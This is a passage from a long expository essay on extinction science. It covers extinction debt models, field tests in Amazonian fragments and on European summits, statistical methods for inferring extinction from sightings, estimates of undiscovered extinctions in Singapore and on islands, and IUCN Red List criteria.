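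When the model includes several species, the best competitor dies out first and the others follow in order of competitive ability. This happens because Tilman and colleagues assumed that strong competitors are poor colonisers. Ecologists have found little evidence for that trade-off in many communities, and in many field studies the dominant species were the least likely to disappear. The delay before extinction doesn't depend on the trade-off, since it also appears in models built on quite different assumptions.

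### The rate of loss in a remnant

Ecologists call the gradual loss of species after habitat shrinks relaxation. Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups*, described it with the equation

dS/dt = −k (S/ρA)^α S

S is the number of species left in a remnant of area A, and ρ is the density of individuals of all species together. The average population of a species is therefore ρA/S, and the bracket is 1 divided by that average. The constants k and α come from data. If α is zero, the bracket has no effect and the remnant loses the same percentage of its species in every generation, which is exponential decay. If α is above zero, that percentage falls over time, because each extinction leaves room for the remaining species to grow more numerous.

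Solving the equation gives

S(t) = S₀ / (1 + kαt/n₀^α)^(1/α)

where S₀ is the starting number of species, n₀ is the average population per species at the start, and t is in generations. Over long periods this is a power law. Two times follow from it:

- the half-life, t₅₀ = n₀^α (2^α − 1)/(αk)
- the time to the first extinction, roughly n₀^α/(kS₀)

Halley and colleagues define the half-life as the time it takes for half the extinction debt (the species doomed to die out) to disappear. But in their equation the number of species keeps falling toward zero, so the half-life is actually the time for half of *all* the species in the remnant to die out. To estimate how many are doomed, a forecaster still needs something like the species–area relationship.

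For tropical forest birds, a remnant of 10 square kilometres has a half-life of 351 years but loses its first species in under 10 years. A remnant of 1,000 square kilometres loses its first species in about 32 years, and its half-life is roughly 2,500 years if scaled up using the paper's exponent for area. The first extinction comes early because it requires the loss of only one species and because species are lost fastest at the start. If a remnant has 100 species and α is 0.5, the first is lost after about 1.2 per cent of the half-life.

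The table compares the two kinds of decay for a remnant with a half-life of 351 years.

| Years since isolation | Species lost, power law (α = 0.5) | Species lost, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | 9% |
| 100 | 20% | 18% |
| 351 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 86% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 99.7% |

For the first century, the curves differ by about two percentage points, far too little for a field survey to detect. They diverge in the tail, where the power law predicts that a few species will die out thousands of years later.

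Halley and colleagues used 385 observations from 43 studies of extinction debt to conclude that the decay follows a power law. They had more than a hundred studies, but only these 43 contained enough information to use. Nearly all the observations are of mammals, birds and reptiles, with seven for invertebrates and eight for plants. Each observation is essentially a pair of species counts, before and after, for one island or fragment, with its area and the time since isolation. From these the team estimated how half-lives grow with population size. They got an α close to 0.5 for every group except invertebrates, where it was 0.31, whereas exponential decay would need an α of zero.

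The evidence for the power law is indirect. The data show that larger remnants lose species more slowly, but the power law follows from this only if the equation is right, because the equation uses the same α for both the effect of area and the shape of the curve. Hardly anyone has counted the species in a remnant often enough to trace the curve directly. The starting counts are also uncertain. Where a study gave none, the team assumed that each fragment had once held every species now found in any of the fragments, which probably exaggerates the losses and makes the estimated half-lives too short.

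In *The rate of species extinction in declining or fragmented ecological communities*, Halley and Pimm (2023) give a simpler reason to doubt exponential decay. It would require every species to face the same risk of extinction. Rare species face a much higher risk, so a new fragment should lose many of them quickly and its common species slowly. That would reconcile two findings that look contradictory. Forest fragments of 1 to 100 square kilometres have lost half their bird species within decades, while Jared Diamond estimated that much larger areas, cut off when the sea rose after the last ice age, took about 10,000 years to lose half of theirs.

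Around 1980, Lovejoy expected 15 to 20 per cent of species to go extinct within twenty years. The equation predicts that over twenty years a 10 square kilometre remnant would lose about 5 per cent of its bird species and a 1,000 square kilometre remnant less than 1 per cent, and even these losses are only local. Delay could therefore explain much of the shortfall in observed extinctions, provided that most of the doomed species live in large remnants. It explains much less if they are confined to small ones, where many of the extinctions should already have happened.

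### Slow declines over large areas

The decay equation assumes that people destroy the habitat suddenly and then leave the remnant alone. Over a whole country or continent, the number of individuals more often falls slowly, and Halley and Pimm found that extinctions then follow a very different course.

In one simulated community, each species' numbers rise and fall with its environment, and a species dies out once it drops below two individuals. One set of runs was based on British birds, with 217 species and about 130 million individuals, and the total number of birds fell by 15.3 per cent a decade. After 250 years, more than 98 per cent of the birds are gone. But only about 1.3 species die out per decade for the first few centuries, or about 32 of the 217 over those 250 years.

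Extinctions are few at first because most of the decline is a loss of common birds. If species are sorted into classes by abundance, with each class twice as abundant as the one below, then halving the whole community moves every species down one class, and only those already in the bottom class die out. Most species start many classes up, so extinctions speed up later, when the classes that contain most of the species reach the bottom. When Halley and Pimm stopped the decline after 200 years without restoring any of the lost birds, species kept dying out, though more slowly.

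Nobody could detect a loss of 1.3 species a decade against the normal turnover of British bird species. Since 2000, people have reintroduced more species to the UK than it has lost. The calculation for insects is more alarming, but also more speculative. Researchers found that the mass of flying insects in German protected areas fell by 75 per cent in 27 years. Halley and Pimm applied that rate of decline to a hypothetical community of 20,000 species with an assumed spread of abundances. In their calculation, extinctions stayed low for a few decades and rose quickly after about fifty years.

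A low extinction count is therefore weak evidence that a large, gradual decline is harmless. But the British result is a projection that assumes every species declines at the same constant rate for centuries. It would be quite different if the losses fell mainly on birds that are already rare.

### When a debt explains too much

Forecasters can use extinction debt to defend a failed forecast. If species they expected to go extinct are still alive, they can say the species are doomed, and if the species are still alive fifty years later, they can say the extinctions are taking longer than expected. Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell objected to ecologists inferring a debt from the gap between forecast and recorded extinctions, but other ways of inferring one have a similar weakness.

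Liao, Peng and Chen (2022), in *Half-millennium evidence suggests that extinction debts of global vertebrates started*, compared where forest vertebrates live today with maps of forest cover for every year from 1500 to 1992. They treated a closer match with old forest cover than with recent cover as a sign of extinction debt. Worldwide, today's distributions of mammals, amphibians and reptiles matched forest cover well for years up to the mid-nineteenth century, and steadily less well for later years.

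In tropical and subtropical broadleaf forests, however, which were the main subject of the extinction forecasts, the match tended to improve over the period. Liao and colleagues suggested that these forests had been less disturbed, that many of their species have small ranges barely affected by the overall loss of forest, or that the animals had adapted to the present landscape. They also suspected that the good match was temporary. Any of this may be true, but the team proposed it after seeing the result. If a worsening match counts as an extinction debt and an improving one as a debt still to come, the method can't show that there is no debt.

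The worldwide result could have other explanations too. The range maps are coarse, and if they show an animal as present across a district where loggers have since cleared most of the forest, past forest cover will match the maps better than present cover, whether or not the animal is doomed. The method also does not show how many species will die out, or when.

A claim about extinction debt can be tested if someone predicts how many species a place will lose, by what date, and under what conditions, and if the place is surveyed at the right time. Halley and colleagues note that a survey is informative only between the first expected extinction and the last. Before that period no extinctions are expected, and after it the number of species no longer depends on when the habitat was lost.

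### Birds in Amazonian fragments

The best test of this kind comes from a forest north of Manaus in Brazil. In 1979, researchers began netting birds in 11 plots of continuous forest before ranchers cleared the land around them, leaving five fragments of 1 hectare, four of 10 and two of 100. In *Understory Bird Communities in Amazonian Rainforest Fragments*, Stouffer, Johnson and colleagues (2011) followed the birds in these fragments up to 2007, about 25 years after most of the clearing. They used the pattern of catches over several days to estimate how many species were present but uncaught.

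Ferraz and colleagues had earlier used the records up to the early 1990s to model the losses, and some of their models could be used to predict later losses. The models that allowed only for extinction predicted many more losses by 2007 than Stouffer and colleagues found, especially in the 10- and 100-hectare fragments. A model that also allowed birds to return was much more accurate.

The table applies the same test to the decay equation. It scales the 351-year half-life down to fragments of this size and compares the predicted loss with the share of the original species that Stouffer and colleagues estimated were missing in 2007.

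| Fragment | Half-life | Predicted loss after 10 years | Predicted loss after 25 years | Estimated missing in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hectare | about 19 years | 33% | 59% | 44–84% |
| 10 hectares | about 50 years | 15% | 32% | 31–45% |
| 100 hectares | about 130 years | 6% | 14% | 8–16% |

The totals agree surprisingly well, although this isn't an independent test, since the studies behind the equation may well include some from these fragments. But the predicted timing is wrong. Under the equation, roughly half of the 25-year loss should have come after the tenth year, and the fragments should still be losing species. Stouffer and colleagues found that the share of missing species changed little after about ten years. Between 2000 and 2007, new arrivals roughly balanced extinctions. A single survey in 2007 would have seemed to confirm the equation, and only repeated surveys could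 show that the decline had stopped.

Some of the missing species would probably have disappeared even without the clearing, because birds come and go in intact forest too. By the end, turnover in most fragments was about the same as it had been before the clearing. Of the 101 species netted at the start, 97 were still in at least one fragment in 2007. The losses were concentrated in a small group, mostly insect-eaters that feed on or near the ground. One antbird, *Myrmornis torquata*, had lived in all 11 plots and was gone from all of them by 2007.

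Stouffer and colleagues reasonably concluded that no significant extinction debt remained in these fragments, but the fragments were never isolated in the way the decay equation requires. The nearest continuous forest was at most 800 metres away, and ranchers abandoned much of the pasture, so by 2007 young forest connected every fragment to the old forest. In Pimm's example of Rock Creek Park, by contrast, every other forest in the region is gone.

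Many of the birds in the small fragments also seem to be visitors. Stouffer and colleagues suspect that these birds often arrive alone, fail to find a mate, and leave or die. If so, the fragments keep their species only because birds keep arriving from the forest nearby, and they would start losing species again if someone cleared that forest.

I think the charge of excusing a failed forecast is weaker against recolonisation than against the tropical results of Liao and colleagues, because Ferraz and colleagues had included recolonisation in one of their models before the 2007 survey. That model could have failed, as the others did. Halley and Pimm later fitted a simulation without recolonisation to the same fragments, using the records up to 1992. In their simulation, a 100-hectare fragment is still losing species after a century.

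### Plants on European summits

Mountain plants are a good place to look for the opposite result, delayed extinctions that are starting to occur. Many are long-lived and slow to respond, and high summits have little farming or fertiliser that could also explain losses. Botanists in the GLORIA monitoring network surveyed the same one-metre-square plots on 62 European summits in 2001, 2008, 2015 and 2022. Johannes Wessely, Stefan Dullinger and colleagues published an analysis of the losses in *Science* in September 2026.

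On average, 21 per cent of the species recorded in a plot in 2001 were missing from it in 2022, according to *High-elevation specialists increasingly disappear from European mountaintop floras* (Dullinger, 2026). The share that botanists failed to find again grew with each survey, and plants adapted to colder conditions than their neighbours were the most likely to disappear. The total number of species per plot still rose over the period, as plants from lower elevations moved in.

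Some of that 21 per cent is certainly noise, because botanists overlook small plants, and plants come and go in a square metre of ground for many reasons. But noise alone would not obviously produce losses that rise from one survey to the next, or that are higher where it has warmed more. Lembrechts (2026), in *Proving extinction is hard. But we can do so now*, writes that every extra 0.1°C of warming over the previous 14 years was associated with a measurable rise in the extinction rate, and that warming explained far more of the pattern than the passage of time did. Plants had also often become scarcer in a plot before they vanished from it, which is hard to explain by a botanist missing them once.

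These extinctions are very local. Borja Jiménez-Alfaro, a botanist at the University of Oviedo, considers the results robust but stresses in Science Media Centre Spain's *European mountain peaks are seeing an increase in plant species* (2026) that a species missing from the plots may still grow elsewhere on the mountain. Another study from the network gives some reason for caution about the cause. In *Widespread thermophilization but weak link to climate warming*, Hausharter, Wessely and colleagues examined the shift towards warmth-loving plants on 53 summits. The shift was linked to temperature when averaged over whole mountain regions, but only weakly in individual plots, where the type of ground and the supply of warmth-loving plants nearby mattered more. The study measured change in the whole community, not extinctions, so both results can be right.

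The summits are losing plants, but it is less certain that an extinction debt is the cause. Lembrechts suggests that these losses may be the first part of a delayed response to decades of past warming. Dullinger says in the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Rising plant extinction rates on European mountain summits* (2026) that this interpretation "needs further investigation". Halley and Pimm would expect losses to accelerate roughly like this if the habitat deteriorated slowly. But losses would also accelerate without an extinction debt if plants responded promptly and the warming sped up, or if newly arrived species were crowding out the existing plants.

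The seven-year survey schedule allows a proper test of extinction debt. Steady decline in a plot is an early warning that a population will disappear from it, so the team could publish a list now of the populations it expects to lose by the next survey, due in 2029, and the number it would expect to lose if there were no debt.

The number of species is misleading in both places. It held steady in the later Amazonian surveys largely because forest birds kept returning to the fragments. On the summits it rose because different plants arrived while the specialists were disappearing. A returning antbird and a lowland herb that has replaced an alpine one each add one species to the count, but only the antbird's return reverses a loss.

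### How late restoration can come

Meyer calculated how long people have to save a doomed species by restoring its habitat. Her model modifies the one-species equation above to account for the difficulty very scarce species have in colonising new sites. Plants may be too far apart to fertilise one another, for instance, or there may be too few packs of animals to found new ones. Below some threshold, the population keeps shrinking even if the habitat comes back, so people have to restore the habitat well before the species would die out.

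In her worked example, the species occupies about 52 per cent of an intact landscape, and destroying more than 20 per cent of the sites eventually drives it extinct. People destroy 25 per cent of the sites, then later restore some of them, leaving 10 per cent of the landscape's sites destroyed. The species recovers if it still occupies more than a tenth of all sites at the time of restoration. Its occupancy takes 122 time units to fall to that level, so restoration after 100 units saves it, but 140 units is too late.

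The deadline depends heavily on how far the destruction exceeds the limit. Meyer's equation gives about 349 units if people destroy 21 per cent of the sites, but only 29 if they destroy half. Just past the limit, the population shrinks so slowly that a survey would hardly detect the decline, and nobody would know that the species was doomed. The slow decline also gives people more time to act, which Meyer calls "perhaps encouraging".

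Planning around this delay would still be risky. The deadline depends on a threshold that ecologists can rarely measure, and a population that looks stable could be far from it or about to cross it. The result also applies to only one species at a time. Some species in a forest are much closer to their thresholds than others, and the rarest may be gone within 10 to 30 years, which is why Halley and colleagues reject the delay as an excuse for leaving the problem to the next generation. Those early losses are also the easiest to miss, since a species with only a few individuals in one patch of forest may die out before any biologist has described it.

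## Extinctions that were never recorded

Before a species can be counted as extinct on the Red List, a taxonomist must describe it, assessors must evaluate it, people must search for it without success, and assessors must agree that it is extinct. An extinction that misses any step goes unrecorded and is called a dark extinction. The probability of recording an extinction is therefore the product of the probabilities of the four steps, so a low probability at any one step is enough to keep most extinctions out of the count.

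Most invertebrate species have never been assessed, so the Red List could not have recorded their extinction. *This is the way the world ends*, a 2024 study of extinctions in Australia, notes that assessors have evaluated 27,363 invertebrate species out of more than 7 million worldwide, or about 0.4 per cent. They list 384 of those, or 1.4 per cent, as extinct. If the same percentage of all 7 million had died out, there would have been about 98,000 extinctions since 1500. That could be too high, because assessors may have concentrated on groups already in trouble, or too low, because they rarely assess undescribed species. Even 98,000 extinctions would average fewer than 200 a year over five centuries, while Myers predicted 40,000 a year.

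Biologists often describe organisms only after they have disappeared. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (2025) compared when extinct genera (groups of closely related species) were described with when they were last seen. At least 33 genera disappeared before they were described, by an average of about 165 years, and 38 disappeared afterwards. Taxonomists can describe a dead species only if it left something behind. They named the Nullarbor long-nosed bandicoot, a small Australian marsupial, in 2018 from museum specimens and bones, according to *Slender-billed curlew*, an article on the October 2025 Red List update. A beetle that lived in one patch of forest is unlikely to have left specimens or remains.

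### Deciding that a species is extinct

Discover Magazine's *How Do We Know When a Species Is Extinct?* explains that for decades the IUCN allowed assessors to declare a species extinct if nobody had seen it for 50 years. In the 1990s the IUCN adopted a stricter test, that there be "no reasonable doubt" that the last individual has died. Its 2019 *Red List Guidelines* require exhaustive surveys of all known or likely habitat throughout the species' historical range, at the right times of day and year and over a period that suits the species' life cycle. The ecological research group IMERSS points out in *IUCN extinction criteria* that it is hard to say how much searching counts as exhaustive.

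The rule is strict because declaring a species extinct too early can help cause its extinction. Conservation money and legal protection usually go to species that people think are alive, so a surviving population may lose both. Conservationists call this mistake the Romeo error, after Romeo, who kills himself because he wrongly believes Juliet is dead. They first used the term for the Cebu flowerpecker, a small bird from the Philippine island of Cebu. Ornithologists had presumed it extinct because they thought none of its forest remained, but they found it again in 1992, 86 years after the previous record. Under the reversed burden of proof that Myers wanted, it would have been listed as extinct for most of that time.

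Declaring a species extinct too late makes the recorded extinction rate lower than the true rate, and it can tie up money in searches for a species that no longer exists. The last confirmed sighting of the slender-billed curlew, a migratory wading bird, was in 1995, but assessors didn't declare it extinct until 2025.

Assessors can tag a Critically Endangered species as "possibly extinct" if it is probably gone but might survive. They weigh evidence of extinction, such as a well-documented decline, severe threats and recent searches that should have found the species, against unsearched habitat, plausible local reports, and habits that make an animal hard to find, such as being silent or nocturnal. The tag is not a separate category, so these species aren't counted as extinct until assessors reclassify them. BirdLife's *2024 Red List update summary* (2024) reports that assessors reclassified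 five birds as extinct that year, four of them Hawaiian honeycreepers.

The guidelines also recommend estimating the probability that the species is extinct. A species with a probability from 0.5 up to 0.9 gets the tag, and one at 0.9 or above goes on the extinct list. Assessors estimate the probability in two ways. One considers whether the known threats were severe enough to eliminate the species locally and whether they operated across its whole range. The other uses the dates of past records and the quality of later searches. If the two estimates disagree and are about equally uncertain, assessors should use the lower one.

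For each failed search, assessors estimate how much of the habitat it covered, how likely the searchers were to come across the species there, and how likely they were to identify it. If these estimates are 80, 70 and 90 per cent, multiplying them gives about a 50 per cent chance that the search would have found a surviving species. If the probability of extinction was 50 per cent beforehand, one such failed search raises it to 67 per cent, and it takes four to pass the 90 per cent threshold.

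That calculation treats the searches as independent, which they often aren't. If every expedition skips the same inaccessible fifth of the habitat, a population could survive there undetected. Assuming a surviving population is equally likely to be anywhere in the habitat, the probability of extinction can't rise above 83 per cent no matter how often people search the rest, so the species would stay "possibly extinct" forever.

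The 0.9 threshold may be sensible for deciding whether to keep protecting a species, but it makes the official count of extinctions too low. Ten species that each have an 80 per cent chance of being extinct add nothing to the count, although about eight of them are probably extinct. The guidelines therefore advise analysts to use the probabilities themselves when estimating how many species have died out.

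### What a long silence means

Biologists have never properly searched for most rare species. For each one, they have only a list of dates on which someone collected, photographed or reported it. In 1993 the statistician Andrew Solow proposed a simple test for inferring extinction from such a list. *Inferring species extinction from sighting data* (McCrea, Cheale and colleagues, 2024) reviews this test and its many successors.

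Suppose people have recorded a species n times in T years, most recently in year t. If the species survives and people are equally likely to see it at any time, each sighting could have fallen anywhere in the T years. The chance that a given sighting fell in the first t years is t/T, so the chance that all n did is

(t/T)^n

With ten sightings over 100 years, the last in year 60, the probability of a gap at least this long if the species still existed is 0.6^10, or about 0.006. The same model gives year 66 as the best estimate of when it died out, with an upper 95 per cent limit of year 81.

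It is easy to misread 0.006 as the chance that the species survives. It is the chance of the silence *if* the species survives, and turning one into the other requires a starting opinion. Solow also gave a formula for how far the record should shift that opinion:

(n − 1) / ((T/t)^(n−1) − 1)

The Bayes factor is the probability of the record if the species survives, divided by its probability if the species died out at some unknown time during the period. In the example it is 0.092, so the record favours extinction by about eleven to one. Someone who began with even odds should now give the species an 8 per cent chance of survival, which is just low enough to list it as extinct. Someone who began 80 per cent sure that it was alive should still give it a 27 per cent chance, and would list it only as possibly extinct.

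The test is sensitive to how people collected the sightings. The table varies the example.

| Circumstances | Calculation | Chance of the silence if the species survives |
|---|---|---|
| Ten sightings, steady searching | 0.6^10 | 0.006 |
| Only three sightings | 0.6^3 | 0.22 |
| Search effort halves after year 60 | (60/80)^10 | 0.06 |
| Search effort falls to a quarter after year 60 | (60/70)^10 | 0.21 |
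| Sightings become gradually rarer throughout | 0.6^5 | 0.08 |
| A doubtful eleventh sighting in year 90 is accepted | 0.9^11 | 0.31 |

The two rows on search effort replace calendar years with years' worth of searching. If people search half as hard after year 60, the last 40 years count as only 20. The adjustment matters because people often stop looking for a species once they believe it is extinct, and the resulting lack of sightings seems to confirm the belief.

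The fifth row assumes that the sighting rate falls with the square root of time, so that it is half as high in year 100 as in year 25. A species usually gets harder to find long before it goes extinct, so a lack of sightings can mean that its population is dwindling rather than gone. Starting from even odds, this change raises the chance that the species survives from 8 to 37 per cent.

Doubtful sightings can matter even more. A single blurred photograph from year 90 would change the result from strong evidence of extinction to almost none. Solow and a colleague analysed the long record of disputed reports of the ivory-billed woodpecker, a bird of the southeastern United States, using two plausible models. In one, the genuine but uncertain sightings came from the same process as the certain ones, and in the other they came from a separate process. The models gave different results on whether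 the bird was extinct. McCrea and colleagues say that the choice between them depends on how people gathered the reports, and that sighting data alone can't show whether a model's assumptions hold. A 2017 evaluation found that having experts grade each report had little effect, and that simply dividing sightings into certain and uncertain was more useful.

Sightings are also not always independent. Many records of the thylacine, a marsupial predator from Tasmania, are bounty payments for dead animals, so the killings that produced these records also helped shrink the population. A publicised bird sighting may encourage less experienced watchers to report the same species.

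The test is weakest for the species most likely to have disappeared. In one study of Madagascan orchids, 31 per cent of the species were known from a single dried specimen. With one specimen (n = 1), the formula reduces to t/T, so a result can reach the conventional 5 per cent level only if that specimen was collected in the first twentieth of the record. McCrea and colleagues conclude that these models should be only one line of evidence in declaring an extinction.

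### Estimating losses among species nobody found

Solow's test needs at least one sighting, so it can't be used for species that died out before anyone recorded them. Ecologists can estimate only how many of these species there were. In *A robust nonparametric method for quantifying undetected extinctions*, Chisholm, Giam and colleagues (2016) first sort every species in a place into four groups, according to whether anyone has detected it and whether it still lives there. Records give the number of species in the two detected groups, and the method estimates the number in the other two.

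Suppose naturalists know of 100 species on an island in 1850. By 1900, 20 of these have died out, and naturalists have discovered another 40. If no survivors remain undiscovered, 40 of the species undetected in 1850 survived to 1900. If undetected species died out at the same 20 per cent rate as known ones, there must have been 50 of them in 1850, and 10 vanished unseen. The records show 20 losses among 140 species, or 14 per cent, but the corrected figure is 30 among 150, or 20 per cent. The records understate the rate because they omit species that died out before anyone found them.

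The full method repeats this over many shorter periods, working back from the present. It needs only the dates of each species' first and last records. *Estimating how many undescribed species have gone extinct* (2014), by Tedesco and colleagues, used an earlier model that assumed constant chances of discovery and extinction. The newer method lets both vary, which is more realistic because land clearing and expeditions come in bursts.

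Both models' estimates can be wrong if undetected species differ from known ones. Rare species are easy to miss and quick to die out, so the undetected group probably loses species faster. Lum, Tedesco and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the relative performance of two undetected-extinction models*, simulated communities in which rare species were more likely to go extinct. When common species were also easier to detect, the two models missed up to 88.7 per cent of the undetected extinctions. When detection didn't depend on abundance, the newer model's estimates were on average 3.1 per cent too high, while the older model's were 62.3 per cent too low.

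Lum and colleagues also applied the models to eight real data sets, including Australian birds and North American bivalves, and found that true extinctions could be 15 to 180 per cent above the recorded number. In three of the eight, species discovered later were more likely to be extinct, which suggests that true losses there were higher still. But even a 180 per cent increase would only multiply the count by 2.8, so in reasonably well-studied groups, dark extinctions of this size could not account for a forecast that was 25 times too high.

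### Singapore

Singapore has lost about 99 per cent of its original forest since the British founded the modern city in 1819, and naturalists have collected there for most of that time. It is therefore one of the few tropical places where ecologists can apply these methods to many groups of species.

The correction for birds is small. Chisholm and colleagues found that 58 of 195 recorded resident species had disappeared, and estimated that another 9.6 (95 per cent range 3.4 to 19.8) had disappeared before anyone recorded them. Including these raises the estimated loss from 30 to 33 per cent.

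Theng, Jusoh and colleagues (2020) estimate in *A comprehensive assessment of diversity loss in a well-documented tropical insect fauna* that undiscovered butterfly losses are nearly as numerous as known ones.

| Singapore's butterflies | Still present | Gone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered | 281 | 132 | 413 |
| Never discovered | assumed to be 0 | 104 (60–162) | 104 |
| Total | 281 | 236 | 517 |

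Known losses are 32 per cent of the known species, and estimated total losses are 46 per cent. The first major butterfly collections date from 1854, when planters were already clearing the forest. The zero in the table is reasonable for a small, intensively surveyed island, but it would be plainly unreasonable for beetles in the Congo.

The figure of 104 may be too low. Butterflies that depended on rarer plants as caterpillars tended to be discovered later and to disappear sooner. Both associations were weak, but together they suggest that the species hardest to find were also the quickest to disappear. Lum and colleagues found large underestimates in that situation.

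In *Extinction rate of discovered and undiscovered plants in Singapore*, Kristensen, Seah and colleagues compiled 34,224 preserved specimens of 2,076 native plant species. They found that 464 of the species, or 22 per cent, had disappeared from the country. Including species lost before anyone discovered them raises the estimate to roughly a third.

In 2023 Ryan Chisholm and his colleagues combined more than 50,000 records of over 3,000 species in ten groups and estimated that Singapore had lost 37 per cent of its species, including those nobody discovered. A 2003 study by Barry Brook and others had put the loss at 73 per cent. Mongabay's *Singapore biodiversity loss is bad but not as bad as previous estimate* (2023) explains that the older study filled the gaps in Singapore's early records by assuming that species from similar habitats in Peninsular Malaysia had once lived in Singapore too.

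The species–area relationship shows why this was a mistake. Singapore has about 1 per cent of the peninsula's area, so with z between 0.15 and 0.25 it should have held only a third to a half of the peninsula's species. Many of the "lost" species had probably never lived there. Brook, an editor for the new paper, agreed that its method was better.

The species–area equation predicts that a 99 per cent loss of habitat will eliminate 50 to 68 per cent of species. The older, higher estimate for Singapore fitted that forecast rather well, whereas the revised figure is below the range. Species that live outside primary forest or cross over from Malaysia may explain some of the difference, but Singapore no longer seems to confirm the usual forecast. Correcting for unrecorded losses raised the estimates for birds, butterflies and plants, yet the best overall estimate was still half the old one because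 the earlier attempt to allow for missing species had overcorrected.

Joseph Wright, a plant ecologist at the Smithsonian Tropical Research Institute, told Mongabay that the study should force a rethink of the idea that humans are causing a sixth mass extinction, but one island can't support that conclusion. Singapore's losses are local, and many of the species survive across the strait in Malaysia, from where some may return. The team itself extrapolates that about 18 per cent of Southeast Asia's species could die out by 2100 if deforestation continues at its current pace. That is less than half the 42 per cent in the 2003 study, but still a very large loss.

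The records contain no amphibian extinctions, which Chisholm found baffling because amphibians are usually among the first animals to suffer when forest disappears. Chisholm suggested that there were too few observations, or that droughts had eliminated the vulnerable species before 1819. If droughts were the cause, no method based on sightings since 1819 could detect those extinctions.

### Birds and plants lost before naturalists arrived

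Bones can extend the record to earlier centuries. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* (Cooke, Sayol and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 1,430 bird species (1,327 to 1,544), or about one in nine of all bird species, have died out over roughly the last 126,000 years. People probably contributed to almost all of these losses. Only some 640 of the extinct species are known, about 220 from written records since 1500 and the rest from bones. The other 788, or 55 per cent, are undiscovered.

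The estimate depends on New Zealand, where researchers have studied the extinct birds unusually thoroughly. Cooke and colleagues modelled the number of known fossil extinctions on 69 archipelagos, using each one's environment and the amount of research done there. They then used the model to estimate how many extinctions would be known if researchers had studied every archipelago as closely as New Zealand. They made three assumptions that lower the total: that New Zealand's record is complete, that there were no undiscovered extinctions on continents, and that there have been none anywhere since written records began.

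The range of 1,327 to 1,544 makes the result look more certain than it is. Cooke and colleagues estimate 875 extinctions for the Pacific alone. Earlier estimates for the region, based on other methods and somewhat different sets of islands and birds, ranged from about 800 to more than 2,000. Other researchers think the highest of these is too high, because volcanoes and tsunamis may have prevented some islands from ever having their own bird species.

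Most of these birds died out long before the Red List's count began. The extinction rate peaked around 1300, at about 80 times the background rate, as people settled Hawaii, New Zealand and other islands in the eastern Pacific, bringing pigs, dogs and rats. The study shows that more than half the losses can go unrecorded even in a group as popular as birds. It can't explain the gap between forecasts and documented extinctions since 1500, because it assumes that no bird extinctions went unnoticed in that period.

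Island plants have also gone extinct without being recorded, and they leave fewer remains. On St Helena, in the South Atlantic, settlers' goats had been eating the vegetation for centuries before botanists made thorough collections. *The diversity of ignorance and the ignorance of diversity*, a 2024 review of unknown extinctions, includes work there by the botanists Phil Lambdon and Quentin Cronk. They use "dark extinction" for the loss of species that people eliminated before scientists discovered them. They use the island's environmental history to date the losses, and accept that most of the plants will never be named.

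### Dark extinctions and the Red List

*Dark extinctions in a rapidly changing world* (Essl, Dullinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly. Its cases range from species that left no trace to species that nobody has formally accepted as extinct despite good evidence, such as museum specimens or ancient DNA. The latter are mostly a backlog that more money and assessors would reduce, but no amount of work on individual species will put species that left no trace on the list.

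In a related comment in *Nature Reviews Biodiversity*, the same team proposed that Red List assessments explicitly recognise dark extinctions. The University of Vienna's *Shining a Light on “Dark Extinctions”* (2026) lists four further proposals: assessing whole groups of species as well as single ones, including all human-caused extinctions no matter how old, reducing the number of species with too little data to classify, and revising the listing criteria if they undercount.

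Assessing whole groups seems the most promising approach, since an estimate that about 104 butterfly species have disappeared from Singapore undiscovered is useful even though nobody can name them. But the IUCN should publish such estimates beside its list of named species instead of adding them to it. The documented total is valuable because somebody has checked every entry, whereas estimates of missing species can be far off, as the 73 per cent estimate for Singapore was.

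A decade earlier, Pincelli Hull and colleagues had argued that extinction counts are a poor way to tell whether a mass extinction is under way, and that biologists should watch for common species becoming rare. Shelton (2015) describes their argument in *Why we might not know if the Earth is experiencing a mass extinction*. The April 2026 preprint *We might not notice a 'mass' extinction* tries to quantify the problem. It defines a mass extinction as the loss of at least 75 per cent of species in under 2 million years. At its estimates of the current rate, 0.004 to 0.053 per cent of species a year, reaching the 75 per cent threshold would take between 2,604 and 34,808 years.

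The preprint combines these rates with different assumptions about how many animal species exist and how fast taxonomists describe them. In 49 per cent of the combinations, biologists would fail to recognise a mass extinction while it was happening. That percentage depends on which combinations the preprint includes, so it isn't the probability of missing a mass extinction.

The preprint's highest assumptions show how the failure could happen. Taxonomists now describe about 13,110 new animal species a year, and the preprint assumes that this number grows by 77 annually. If there are 163.2 million animal species and 0.053 per cent of them die out each year, whether described or not, taxonomists would need about 1,400 years to describe all the survivors. By then, roughly 40 per cent of the species undescribed today would have died out without a description. Even this estimate assumes that taxonomists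 eventually describe more than 120,000 new animal species a year, about nine times as many as now.

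## Threat lists, population trends and past extinctions as guides to future losses

Taxonomists would need 1,400 years to describe every surviving animal species, so biologists look for earlier signs of extinction. They count the species that assessors consider threatened, measure whether wild populations are shrinking, or assume that species will go on dying out as they did in the past. Estimating the number of extinctions from any of these proxies requires an extra assumption that doesn't come from the data.

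### How assessors assign threat categories

The first Red Lists used vague categories, and experts applied them inconsistently. In 1988 the IUCN asked the biologist Georgina Mace to lead work on a replacement, and in 1994 it adopted numerical rules. *Measuring trends in extinction risk* (Butchart, Akçakaya and colleagues, 2025) reviews their later use. Assessors compare each species with five criteria, which cover how fast its population is falling, how small the population is, how small its range has become, and how likely it is to die out. A species has to meet only one of them. A fall of 80 per cent over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, normally makes a species Critically Endangered, while 50 per cent makes it Endangered and 30 per cent Vulnerable. A species with fewer than 50 mature individuals is Critically Endangered even if its numbers are steady.

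The categories are broad, so a rough population estimate is often enough to choose the right one. But the list is slow to reflect changes. A population can shrink a great deal without crossing a threshold, and many species wait years for reassessment because money is short.

Simply counting the threatened species in successive Red Lists would be misleading, because most changes of category come from better information or revised taxonomy. The Red List Index therefore includes only the changes that assessors judge to be genuine. It gives each species a weight from 0 for Least Concern to 5 for Extinct, and then calculates

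RLI = 1 − (sum of all the weights) / (5 × number of species)

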